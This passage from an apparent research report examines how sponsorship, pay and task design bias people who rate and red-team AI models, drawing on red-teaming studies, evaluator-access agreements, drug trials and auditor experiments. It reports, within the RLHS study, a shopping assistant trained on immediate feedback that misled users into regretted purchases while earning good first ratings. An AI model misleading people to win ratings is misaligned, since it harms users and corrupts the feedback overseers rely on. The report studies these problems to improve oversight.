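| The three reviewers alone | Slightly higher | 0.55 |

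If about 35% of attempts succeeded, the rate the testers reported across the whole exercise, a kappa of 0.55 means that two reviewers agreed about 80% of the time, compared with 55% by chance. Agreement was lower when the testers' own ratings were included, so they apparently judged their work a little differently. These figures don't show whether the testers rated themselves too favorably. They may have known better than the reviewers what they had been trying to get.

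These results are from 2022, but researchers still disagree about what counts as a successful attack. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. They then applied eight automated evaluators to the same 1,040 answers from two older models. All eight agreed on 928 answers, nearly always that the attack had failed. But they disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that a human annotator had counted as successful attacks.

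For one model, the reported attack success rate was 1.9% with one evaluator and 7.7% with another, although both judged the same 520 answers. A company that wanted a reassuring number could report the first without lying. Neither figure was especially accurate, because the first evaluator missed many answers to requests for misinformation and the second flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

Some evaluators count an attack as successful whenever the model doesn't refuse. In one of Wan and colleagues' examples, this rule would count an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla as a success, even though the model's output had labeled it false. Ethical fading would predict a score like this, which no longer measures harm. But checking for refusals is easy, and many researchers adopted their criteria from earlier work, so their choice of rule is weak evidence of what they were thinking.

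Wan and colleagues' human labels came from one person, who admits that an annotator can't always tell whether code would work or whether a claim about an unfamiliar country is true. Both studies show that verdicts are uncertain enough for a sponsor's interest to affect them, but neither shows that this happens, because neither varied who the reviewers worked for.

### The strain of playing the attacker

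In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labeled data or red-teamed AI, and interviewed 22. Nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did red-teaming. Some described moral injury, the lasting guilt or shame that can follow from acting against one's own values. One had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how the bloggers talk. The researchers found that the better people were at making a model produce harmful text, the worse they could feel about themselves.

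In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) suggest that red-teaming may be stressful because red-teamers play people who want harmful material, whereas moderators read it. They cite an experiment in which people showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a virtual character, although they knew that nobody was being hurt. The stress was weaker when the character communicated only by text, as most chatbots do. The paper bases its argument on such parallels and on comparisons with other professions, such as acting, and has no new data on red-teamers.

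Guilt is evidence against the idea that testers lose sight of harm, since people who feel guilty about what they produced have noticed the harm in it. But guilt may cause a different problem, because testers who feel bad when they succeed have a reason to stop early or stick to milder topics, whatever the sponsor wants. This is an inference, since none of these studies measured whether distressed testers found less.

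How red-teamers cope could also affect the results. One liked using prepared prompts because it was reassuring to think "I didn't come up with this". That resembles Moore's suggestion that people disown their immoral acts, and relying on such prompts limits the search to somebody else's list. Another worker warned that becoming hardened to harmful content can cloud one's judgment, which fits the experiments on repeated exposure. But a third felt both hardened and hypersensitive, so strain could make severity ratings either milder or harsher.

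The people who reviewed attempts for Ganguli and colleagues reported little distress. On a scale from 0 to 4, they averaged 0.31 for feeling upset and 0.24 for feeling ashamed, though the survey drew only 49 responses from 15 people. Some called the tasks fun. Their enjoyment might mean the work had become a game, but they could also skip disturbing conversations and talk to the researchers directly. The testers could choose their own topics and said they felt motivated by a mission to make AI less harmful.

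### What outside testers may say

Hiring outsiders doesn't remove the sponsor's influence. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that outside evaluations usually happen because an AI company agrees to or pays for them, and that the company controls the terms in both cases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that assessors who need access to the next model may feel implicit pressure to avoid unwelcome findings. This argument rests on incentives, and the effect has not yet been measured.

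In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators deep access and the freedom to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two unnamed people, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they worried about exposing trade secrets. The companies also choose their evaluators. A third person said that what a lab considers a trade secret can overlap with the information outsiders need to judge a model's risks.

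The arrangements have since become more concrete. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, is getting employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments, and that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR and three other organizations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls that pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

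Under one of these agreements, six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses the organization's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without that explanation, readers couldn't tell if the search was narrow, and they would be more likely to take a lack of reported problems as evidence of safety.

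Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix faults before evaluators publish them. A delay protects users from anyone who would exploit the fault, but it also gives the company a chance to dispute the finding. The company has no reason to dispute a report of no faults. Suppose it challenges every serious finding and wrongly persuades the evaluators to drop one in ten. If nobody rechecks the reassuring results, all the errors from this process will be too lenient.

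Researchers who test a model without an agreement have no contract to lose, but they may have less protection. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* describes calls for a safe harbor, which would protect them from bans and lawsuits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes one for invited evaluators too. It also proposes settling access rights before a review begins, so that the developer can't restrict access once the evaluators find something worrying.

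### A comparison with drug trials

The clearest way to test whether sponsorship matters is to give employees and outsiders the same model, instructions and time, and compare what they find. Ganguli and colleagues offer only an informal comparison, in which Anthropic's staff found successful types of attack that were missing from the crowd workers' data. But the staff presumably knew the models better. The workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk also earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, and some reused one template many times to finish faster.

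Medicine has much better data, though only as an analogy. A 2012 review by Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical research, combined 48 studies comparing trials by funding source. According to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, industry-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely to report a positive outcome (95% interval 1.21 to 1.44). If half of the independently funded studies were positive, about 66% of the industry-funded ones would be. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* adds that the review also found industry-sponsored studies less likely to find harms, and harms are closer to what red-teamers look for.

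Later research has found the same pattern. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that a 2017 update, covering 75 studies of more than 8,000 trials, had results the same as or similar to those of earlier reviews. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 industry-funded trials. Results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding.

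Sponsorship may not have caused all of this difference, because companies can choose to test the drugs they expect to work. The pattern is also less consistent in surgery, where five of 11 studies found a link between funding and positive results.

In the 2012 review, industry-funded trials did not differ from others in their risk of bias, a standard measure of how well researchers conducted a trial. They may have reported better results because their conclusions went beyond their data. In red-teaming, bias could likewise appear in the summary of a careful test, making the findings sound milder than they are.

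The size of the effect in drug trials can't carry over to red-teaming. Drug trials usually follow a fixed protocol, while red-teamers decide where to look as they go, which leaves more room for bias. But a drug company hopes for a positive result, while a developer may want testers to find faults.

### Testers who gain from finding faults

Paying per finding reverses the incentive. A bounty hunter who earns more for a "critical" fault than for a "minor" one has a reason to rate faults as critical. Motivated blindness would then mean overlooking evidence that a fault is harmless, for instance that the dangerous instructions wouldn't work. The company's own reviewer has a reason to rate the same fault as minor. These biases don't necessarily cancel out, because the company usually decides what to pay.

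Bounties can also draw red-teamers away from deep faults. Suppose a shallow fault takes an hour to find and earns $100, while a deep one takes 40 hours and earns $2,000. Shallow faults then pay twice as much per hour, so the developer will receive many reports of them and may conclude that the model has no deep ones.

Beliefs and reputation can have a similar effect without any bounty. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people consider advanced AI a grave danger. An evaluator who shares that view might read an ambiguous result as alarming, much as an employee might read it as harmless. The ties could motivate exaggeration, but they don't show that any particular finding was exaggerated. To measure either bias, people with no stake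 in the result would have to rate the same faults without knowing who reported them.

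## Changing who hires, pays and checks the raters

People with no stake in a result can measure other people's bias, but if they do the judging themselves, much of that bias may never arise. A rater who doesn't notice that she favors the sponsor can't correct herself, however often the guidelines tell her to be objective, so the developer has to change the arrangement that biases her. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, similarly argue that most doctors with ties to drug companies mean well, but that wanting to be objective isn't enough if people are bad at it.

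### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting industrial plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system for two years on 473 plants. They moved a random half of the plants to the new system, which had four parts:

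1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900). Plants outside the new system paid about 24,000, often less than it cost to take the measurements.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

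The lowest fee was a third less than the highest, so this was not the kind of weak sanction that can make behavior worse.

The colleges also repeated some readings at plants under the old system and found that auditors there had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, the auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while the colleges found that 59% were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass without looking odd.

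The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The plants also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The average reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. Better auditors therefore can't explain the result. The extra income can't explain it either, because the same firms could have spent it on honest work at all the plants they audited.

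Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the four parts separately, so they tested them together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this part helped. But the pay began at the same time at every plant in the new system, so another change that year could have contributed. Under the old rules, dishonest auditors could already lose their license, and a firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Those safeguards had not been enough while the plants chose and paid their auditors.

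### Changing reports and changing beliefs

The result seems to conflict with the experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, in which different pay schemes did not significantly change how far agents' private valuations favoured their own side.

The simplest explanation is that many of the Gujarat auditors knew what they were doing. Someone who writes down a reading without taking a sample knows the reading is made up. Money and surprise checks can stop that, but they may do little for an agent who sincerely believes a slanted valuation. Unlike the laboratory experiments, which measured agents' beliefs, the trial measured auditors' reports.

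The laboratory schemes also changed only the pay, and every agent still represented a buyer or a seller. In Gujarat, the auditors no longer depended on the plant for their job. That could have reduced unnoticed bias as well as fraud, but the trial can't separate the two. The laboratory groups were also small, so pay may have had a modest effect that went undetected.

If this explanation is right, better pay and surprise checks should mainly prevent shortcuts that raters know they are taking. To reduce bias that raters don't notice, a developer would have to change who the raters work for, or what they know about their employer.

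### When disclosure makes advice worse

A cheaper option is to leave the conflict of interest in place and disclose it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that this can backfire. They had 147 students play either advisors, who examined jars of coins closely, or estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from a distance. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisors also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives these averages:

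| What advisors were paid for | Their advice | Their own private estimate | Estimators' guess | Size of estimators' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $15.62 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| High guesses, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.79 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $16.95 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure led advisors to raise their advice by $4. Estimators trusted the advice less, but not enough to offset the increase. Their guesses also became more scattered, which is why their errors grew even though their average guess was almost exactly right.

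Cain and colleagues offer two reasons why the advice was higher. Advisors may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say, or because they feel free to mislead someone who has been warned. The second reason is a form of moral licensing, for which the wider evidence is weak, and the first could explain the result without it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore later studied both in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Whichever is right, the extra exaggeration was probably deliberate, because disclosure hardly changed what the advisors privately believed.

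People had underestimated the coins, so inflated advice happened to be more accurate. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with house prices and 261 participants. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. On average, advisors paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict of interest suggested $236,000, and those who had to disclose the conflict suggested $255,000.

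Later tests were more favorable to disclosure. *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) reports an experiment with 202 students in which investors could refuse to invest and, in some groups, pay to have a bad adviser fined. The advice was off by an average of 20 points with neither disclosure nor fines, 15 with disclosure alone, 20 with fines alone and 10 with both. Only the last result clearly differed from the rest. Cain and Banker object that such experiments make lying unrealistically easy to identify. A doctor or a rater can usually say that the case was unclear, but Church and Kuang's advisers knew the range in which the true value lay, and the fine was certain if their advice was too far off and the investor had lost money and chosen to punish them.

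Disclosure has a more basic problem in AI training, because it works only if someone discounts the biased judgment, and a reward model doesn't account for who the rater was. A developer could give less weight to labels from raters with a conflict, but would first need to know how large the bias was. Disclosure is more useful in a red-team report, which people read, but the coin experiment suggests that readers will discount too little and that some testers will feel freer to slant their findings.

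### Assigning the work

The old system in Gujarat most resembles the outside evaluation of AI models, in which the developer usually chooses and pays the evaluator. Under a similar reform, developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would use it to hire a randomly chosen evaluator for each model at a fixed fee. Rechecking would be harder than in Gujarat, where the colleges could sample the same chimney again. A second red team can repeat a successful attack, but it has to search again from the start to check a report that found no faults.

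Raters seldom depend on a lab for their next job as directly as an auditor depends on a plant, so random assignment has less to correct. It would still stop raters from choosing the easiest tasks and managers from sending release evaluations to people known for leniency. It would also make individual bias easier to see. If raters each get 200 answers drawn at random from the same pool and flag 30 on average, chance is unlikely to explain why someone flags only 10. But comparing raters can't reveal leniency they all share. Mathur and colleagues' work on annotation supports only giving each worker the items in a separate random order.

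Rotation has similar limits. Changing raters' projects often would give them less time to learn what a particular reviewer likes, but it would also waste their experience. Rotating the reviewers instead would preserve much of that experience. Raters may keep their old habits after either change, since people who had trained an AI in Treiman and colleagues' experiments kept responding differently after the training ended. Rotation can also fail when each new auditor has the same reason to please the client, as the Gujarat rules show.

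### Hiding the sponsor and the purpose

Hiding which model belongs to the sponsor targets unnoticed bias more directly. Since this gave mixed results with AI judges, developers should test the effect on their own raters. They should also ask raters to guess which answer came from the sponsor's model. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, raters are recognizing the model by its style.

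Developers can also hide the purpose of the work. Raters have more reason to be lenient in a release evaluation, so developers could mix the answers from one into the ordinary queue. If raters have to be told who the sponsor is, developers should tell them after the rating, since financial advisors gave less biased advice when they learned of their commission only after evaluating the investments.

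Not telling raters whose chatbot they are rating has a drawback if it makes them feel less responsible. The students who trained an algorithm with other people chose more selfishly than those who trained it alone, and a rater who knows nothing about the product might care even less. She can still know that patients will read the answers without knowing whose chatbot will give them.

### Paying the same for every verdict

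Many raters already earn a fixed amount per task or per hour, but in practice their pay still depends on their verdict if only a "harmful" label requires a written explanation. Requiring an equally long explanation for "harmless", or paying separately for the time an explanation takes, would remove that dependence.

The fee also has to cover the work. Suppose a task pays $1, reading the answers takes two minutes, and checking a medical claim takes another three. A rater who checks the claim earns $12 an hour, while one who doesn't earns $30. In Gujarat, the higher fee was probably necessary but not enough on its own. Duflo and colleagues estimate that honest measurement cost auditors about 26,000 rupees more per plant, while the average fee rose by 21,000 rupees.

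### Rechecks and hidden test questions

A flat fee doesn't reward care, so developers also need a way to check raters' work. Having an expert relabel a sample of each rater's work is the obvious method, but it is inefficient for preference labels because careful raters may agree with the expert barely more often than careless ones. On the earlier pair of answers, two careful people agree 52% of the time, while someone flipping a coin would agree with the expert 50% of the time.

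*How Humans Help LLMs* estimates how many labels an expert would have to inspect to tell a careful rater from a careless one. In three of four preference datasets, the estimate was roughly 100 to 500 per rater, even on optimistic assumptions. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week and the company assesses her weekly, the expert would have to inspect roughly 10% to 50% of her work. Checking that much would defeat much of the purpose of hiring raters, and the expert's own work would also need checking.

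Hidden test questions reduce the number by using only pairs with a clear answer. If a careful rater has a 95% chance of getting each question right, they will get at least nine out of ten right about 91% of the time, while someone guessing at random will do so about 1% of the time.

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that the questions should also look like ordinary tasks, so that raters treat them the same way. They chose pairs of answers for which a reward model predicted the better answer with high confidence. In an experiment with 90 online annotators, they compared these hidden questions with obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who got all the hidden questions right were more accurate on the rest of the task than those who missed at least one, and the gap was larger than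 for the attention checks. The hidden questions were therefore better at identifying careful annotators, but the comparison doesn't establish that they made anyone more careful.

If a reward model is used to choose the questions and past raters favored flattery, the model may score flattering answers much higher, and the test will then fail the raters who resist flattery. People with no stake in the product should therefore write or at least review the test's answers. Questions with clear answers also leave out the close calls, where people find it easiest to excuse a lapse.

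### A bonus for consistency, with numbers

*How Humans Help LLMs* proposes a check that needs no expert and no answer key. The company slips some pairs into a rater's queue a second time and pays a bonus if enough of the repeated labels match. The paper assumes that a rater labels a share η of pairs carefully and flips a coin on the others. If even a careful rater is undecided on a share δ of pairs and guesses, then:

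chance that a repeated label matches = 1/2 + η × (1 − δ) / 2

Suppose δ is 10%, the company repeats 100 pairs, and it pays $50 for at least 90 matches.

| Labels made carefully (η) | Chance that each repeat matches | Chance of earning the bonus | Expected bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93% | 89% | $45 |
| 80% | 86% | 16% | $8 |
| 50% | 73% | almost none | about $0 |

Going from 80% to 95% is worth about $37 to the rater. If she labels 1,000 pairs a week, she has to take care over 150 more of them, which works out to 25 cents each. At $20 an hour, 25 cents pays for about 44 seconds. The bonus is therefore large enough to make her read more closely, but it would have to be about $200 to make her spend three minutes checking a source.

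A single cutoff also lets a rater who is confident of passing relax until she only just passes. The paper proves that pay that rises steadily with the number of matches works better as the company checks more labels. Quadrupling the checks eventually cuts the company's loss from not being able to observe care directly to about a quarter under steady pay, but only to a little under half under a bonus.

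The most serious problem is that the model assumes every careless label is random. A rater who always picks the longer or more flattering answer will agree with herself every time, with almost no effort. The scheme reduces random error, which a developer can already average out by collecting more labels, and it may encourage the simple shortcuts that lead raters to make the same errors.

### Paying raters for agreeing with each other

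Peer prediction pays people based on how their answers relate to other people's, so it doesn't require a known right answer. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple version for rankings. Suppose a rater ranks three chatbot answers A, B, C, and a randomly chosen colleague ranks them A, C, B. They agree that A beats both B and C but disagree about B and C, so the rater is paid for two of the three pairs.

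Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is a rater's best strategy if, given everything she knows, each of her honest comparisons is more likely to match another rater's than to contradict it. Honesty then improves her chances of reaching any level of pay, so the result also holds for people who dislike risk. The condition is reasonable when everyone sees the same true order with some random error. On simulated rankings and a dataset of sushi preferences, the payments corresponded more closely to the quality of people's reports than those from the other rules they tested. Chen and colleagues did not test the method on people rating AI outputs.

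The condition fails for a rater who notices an error that most others miss. Suppose 30% of raters notice an invented citation, and matching another rater's judgment pays 10 cents. A rater who notices it and knows how few others do can expect to earn 3 cents for marking the answer down and 7 cents for keeping quiet. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that paying for agreement can lead people to suppress a minority view. The payment is also the same whether raters agree because they share knowledge or because they share a taste for flattery.

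*Carrot and Stick* (2024) uses a more elaborate rule that scores a rater's comparison of one pair against two other people's comparisons of related pairs. This makes simple copying less rewarding, but the rule still relies on other raters to reveal the true order.

People may also not behave as the theory predicts. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which Mechanical Turk workers played a very simple peer-prediction game. They soon settled on untruthful answers that paid better, and people with no financial reason to be truthful answered more honestly. Telling the truth took no effort in that game, so the payments couldn't help by making people work harder. They might help more in rating work, which takes effort, but a developer should compare them with flat pay before relying on them.

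### Judgments without a known answer

One objection to these checks is that moral judgments often have no right answer. A second air sample can show that an auditor's reading was false, but there is no comparable test for whether a chatbot's answer about euthanasia was too blunt.

Many rating tasks involve facts that developers can recheck, such as whether a citation exists or a dose is lethal. Developers can also check what the rater did, for instance whether she opened the source. But these checks could steer raters' attention towards whatever is easy to verify, and they would not settle how to weigh bluntness against kindness.

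The rest can be checked against the rater's own standards. She needs to see each pair again with more time and no hint of who is paying, because under the same conditions she may lapse in the same way twice. If she then changes her mind in a consistent direction, her ordinary working conditions were probably affecting her labels. The second label isn't necessarily correct, and if raters are there to exercise authority of their own, as in one of the roles Coyne describes, the company should not replace their votes with an expert's.

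A developer can also compare groups of raters instead of checking individuals. Suppose a random half of the raters know that the sponsor made the answers. If they label 20% of the answers "harmful" and the other half label 26%, that knowledge has changed people's judgments, whatever the right rate is. The developer can't identify the wrong labels from this comparison, but can see which arrangement to change.

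## Changing the rating task and correcting the labels

A developer that can't change whom its raters work for can still change the rating task or correct the labels afterwards. Some of these remedies address lapses raters know about, and others address lapses they don't notice. Most tests of these remedies used students, shoppers or simulated labels instead of people who rate chatbots.

### Pledges and moral reminders

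The easiest remedy is to remind raters of ethics before they start. In 2008 Mazar, Amir and Ariely reported that such a reminder reduced cheating among students who solved number puzzles and reported their own scores, with a chance of winning $10 for each puzzle. Among students who could cheat, those who had first listed books from high school reported solving an average of 4.22 puzzles, while those who had tried to recall the Ten Commandments reported 2.77.

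The effect disappeared when other laboratories repeated the experiment, using a procedure the original authors had approved. *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) combined results from 4,674 students at 19 laboratories. Among those who could cheat, students who had recalled the Commandments reported solving 0.11 more puzzles than the others (95% interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more). The signing-first result had also failed to replicate before its retraction, so there is little reason to expect a general appeal to ethics to improve labels.

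Pledges to do something specific have better support. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) compared 21 pledges among 21,506 people in the United States and Britain. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then reported their income, knowing that the researchers would tax it and give the tax to the Red Cross. They could lie without penalty. Ten of the pledges increased the share of income people reported by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior—If the Wording Is Right* reports that 31.3% of people lied without a pledge, compared with 18.5% after the most effective one.

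That pledge specifically committed participants to honestly report their final income from the sorting task. The next most effective pledge stated that misreporting was forbidden. Pledges about being an honest person or earning other people's trust had no significant effect. According to IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025), placing the pledge right before participants reported their income made no statistically significant difference.

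Self-concept maintenance can explain why specific wording works, because it leaves people fewer excuses. But the same theory predicted that the Ten Commandments would help, so these results support it only in part. (Mazar and Ariely, two of its three authors, are also among the authors of the pledge study.)

By inference, the pledge "I will open every cited source before I mark an answer as accurate" should work better for raters than "I will rate responsibly". People in the tax game knew what they had earned, so the pledges reduced deliberate lies. A pledge about a procedure might also prevent some unnoticed lapses, because a rater knows whether she opened a source, even if she doesn't notice that a citation is invented. However, participants made one report soon after pledging, while raters make hundreds of judgments, so the effect could wear off.

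### Telling raters what the model can do

Raters' beliefs about a model can also affect their labels. Someone who thinks a chatbot nearly always gets doses right has less reason to check them.

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested the influence of such beliefs with a simulated self-driving car. They told online participants that their preferences would help improve the car, and showed them 15 pairs of videos, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. The faster drive was legal, but a car that imitated it imperfectly might hit somebody. Before seeing the pairs, some participants had watched the car crash, some had watched it drive well, and the rest had seen no video.

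People who had watched the crash chose more cautiously than people who had watched good driving (p = .015). The difference was fairly small. A randomly chosen person from the crash group would be more cautious than a randomly chosen person from the good-driving group about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The researchers kept only 146 of 259 participants after attention checks and analyzed only answers given with extreme confidence, so the effect on ordinary rating work is uncertain.

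The experiment didn't measure whether either video led to better labels. Dandekar and colleagues used a computer simulation to test how raters' beliefs affected an agent that had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. Labels from simulated raters with accurate beliefs about the agent usually led to better scores. When the agent acted at random half the time, labels from a rater who knew this led to an average score of −7.4, against −8.5 for a rater who assumed the agent was perfect. But when the agent acted at random only 10% of the time, the rater who assumed perfection got the better result (3.1 against 1.5).

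Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a model's known limitations, or occasionally showing them its current behavior. Doing so gives the sponsor another way to influence the labels, because raters who see only the model's best answers may become more lenient. A random sample of recent answers would be harder to slant.

### Judging side by side

People often judge an option differently when they compare it with another than when they see it alone. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2012) had 554 students play employers, who were paid according to how well their worker did on a math or word task. The employers knew each candidate's gender and score in an earlier round, though gender did not predict performance. They could hire a candidate or accept a random worker from a pool whose average score was 10.

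| Choice in the math task | Saw one candidate | Saw both candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the man who had scored 9 | 65% | 3% |
| Took the woman who had scored 10 | 44% | 57% |

Across both tasks, 51% of employers who saw one candidate chose a below-average worker, compared with 8% of those who saw two. Random choices would have produced 50% and 33%, so the extra option explains less than half of the drop.

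Bohnet and colleagues suggest that the result may occur because comparison makes people reason more carefully or because the second candidate gives them more information. They also connect the result to the "want" and "should" selves, since a comparison may bring out the "should" self.

Preference labels already come from comparisons, so showing raters a second answer for reference would matter mainly for judgments of a single answer, such as harm scores and thumbs-up clicks. A rater who cares about drug interactions is more likely to notice a missing warning if the answer beside it contains one. If both answers leave it out, the comparison won't help.

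Comparison doesn't always favor the more ethical option either. Bohnet and colleagues describe an older experiment on dividing money. People who saw one division at a time preferred an equal split, but people who saw two preferred an unequal one that paid both sides more. Comparison seems to favor whatever is easier to weigh side by side. For two chatbot answers, that could be length or detail, which raters can see at a glance, unlike accuracy. This is an inference, since none of these participants were rating AI.

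### Judging without knowing one's own position

A person who doesn't know which side of a rule she will be on can't slant it in her own favor. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea in five studies in which 2,508 participants chose principles for an AI system. People who did not know their own position more often chose principles that put the worst-off first, and more often endorsed that choice on reflection. Concern for fairness explained the pattern better than political views or attitudes to risk. Klockmann and colleagues found a similar effect when a coin toss left dictators unsure whose payoff they would share.

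These participants chose principles rather than rating answers, so the closest equivalent in AI training is writing the guidelines. A team could decide what counts as a "critical" fault before anyone knows how often its own model produces one, because once it has seen the results, it has an obvious reason to prefer a lenient definition.

Applying the idea to individual labels is harder, because a rater can't forget who pays her. The developer can hide the sponsor, or ask her to imagine being anyone whom the answer might affect. Imagining this may be less effective than not knowing who the sponsor is. Weidinger and colleagues compared people who didn't know their own position with people who did, so their studies don't show how well someone can set that knowledge aside.

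### Judging after the consequences

Raters usually judge advice before anyone has acted on it, so they have to predict whether it will help. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that this rewards a chatbot for making people too optimistic. They propose showing the evaluator a simulated outcome first. A simulated user reads the advice and makes a decision, a language model simulates what happens next, and the evaluator then gives feedback. If the model that simulates the outcome doesn't see the conversation, the chatbot can't improve its score by making false promises, even when the simulation is imperfect.

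The researchers trained one shopping assistant on immediate feedback and another on feedback given after a simulated outcome. An AI judge provided the feedback in both cases. Then 200 people each used one of the two assistants to look for a product that met a particular requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They rated the assistant straight after the conversation and again after the researchers had told buyers whether the product was suitable. Those who bought nothing received no new information.

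| Result among the 200 users | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

(The value was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on the price.)

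The two assistants received nearly the same first ratings, although one of them often misled people. Users' ratings of the misleading assistant fell by more than a point once they knew the outcome. This is direct evidence about users, but applying it to paid raters is still an inference, and the training itself involved no human feedback.

Showing raters the outcome should reduce willful ignorance, because they receive the information without having to look for it. It could also reduce ethical fading, because a rater who reads that a patient took two drugs together and collapsed will find it hard to treat the matter as a question of style.

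But shopping is an unusually easy case, since a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. Sound medical advice can still lead to a bad outcome, and a rater who sees one such outcome may rate good advice poorly. A developer would have to show the rater a range of likely outcomes, including the harms that raters tend to overlook. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture complicated long-term effects.

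### Asking for reasons

Requiring raters to justify each label may not make them more careful. In Wu's choice blindness experiment, many people wrote justifications for an answer they had rejected. These justifications were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write, so a reviewer couldn't have identified them by length or writing time. Wu also recounts an older experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and none mentioned its position as a reason.

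Writing reasons after choosing could even make a bias harder to correct. In other studies Wu cites, people who had unknowingly defended a choice they hadn't made later tended to prefer that option. A rater who explains why she liked a flattering answer may similarly come to like flattery more.

Wu therefore suggests having raters state their criteria before they see the answers. For example, a rater who reads a question about two medicines would first write "must warn about interactions". She would then have to contradict her own note to prefer an answer without the warning. Wu did not test this proposal. It also depends on the rater thinking of the harm in advance, which she may not do for unfamiliar subjects.

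### Giving doubtful labels less weight

If the labels already exist, a developer can reduce the influence of those that look biased. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that contains a rationality parameter, β:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β × (r_A − r_B))

Here r is the reward model's score for an answer. With β at 1, this is the ordinary formula. With β at 0, the predicted chance is always 50%, so the label provides no information about the scores. In between, a label for A pushes the gap between the scores upwards with a force of:

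β × (1 − predicted chance that the rater prefers A)

When the two scores start out equal, this is β/2, so a label with a β of 0.05 has one twentieth of the usual effect.

Lowering β has much effect only if some labels get a lower β than others. If β falls by the same amount for every label, the reward model can compensate by making all the gaps larger. For example, if 60% of labels favor A, a gap of 0.4 fits them when β is 1, and a gap of 4 fits them equally well when β is 0.1.
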